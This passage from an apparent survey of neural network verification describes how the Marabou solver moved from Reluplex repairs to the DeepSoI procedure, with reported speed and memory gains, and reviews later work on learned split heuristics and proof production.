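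Satisfiable queries can also be solved by programs that search for counterexamples without trying to prove anything, such as AutoAttack, a strong one for image classifiers. For 40 images on each of three networks, Wu and colleagues used AutoAttack to find the smallest change it could that altered the image's classification, then used DeepSoI to look for a smaller one. DeepSoI succeeded in 53.3% of these 120 cases and reduced the size of the change by a median of 22%. It can therefore find some solutions that a good direct search misses.

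### What Marabou runs now

*Marabou 2.0* reports that DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default procedure at each search state and consistently performs better. On 745 queries from four applications, the new version was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. These gains also come from faster preprocessing, splits that change only bounds, and better bound tightening, so they do not measure the effect of dropping repairs alone.

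The README for *Marabou* likewise names DeepSoI as the default and recommends using Gurobi for the linear programs. With these settings, neither the repair rules nor Marabou's own simplex engine does the main search. The README also recommends running several copies of the solver on the same query with different random seeds. DeepSoI picks its flips at random, so each copy explores the phases in a different order.

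Research on Marabou has since concentrated on splits. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses which ReLU to split next and which phase to try first. For each neuron, the program receives the current bounds, the ReLU error, the polarity and an estimate of how much a split would improve the bounds. It can therefore prefer different neurons at different stages of the search, whereas a fixed heuristic applies one rule throughout. On ACAS Xu queries, it reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20% compared with Marabou's fixed heuristics. It is meant for repeated queries on the same network, where experience from earlier runs is likely to help.

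It is less clear whether any mode of Marabou still uses the original repairs. *Marabou 2.0* does not name one. The most likely candidate is proof production, which supports only some of Marabou's features, but the paper does not say whether DeepSoI is among them. *PICID* builds on the proof-producing version and does not say how its theory solver looks for an assignment while some phases are not yet fixed. Once the SAT solver has fixed every phase, the remaining problem is linear, so no repairs are needed.

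*Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a tutorial from July 2026 (Isac, 2026), presents the basic algorithm without repairs. The solver finds an assignment for the linear constraints, checks the activation functions and splits if any is violated. Isac still lists "lazy" splits among the ways to keep the search tree small. The branching options include polarity and "relu-violation", whose name suggests that Marabou can still choose splits by how often a ReLU has been violated, as Reluplex did.
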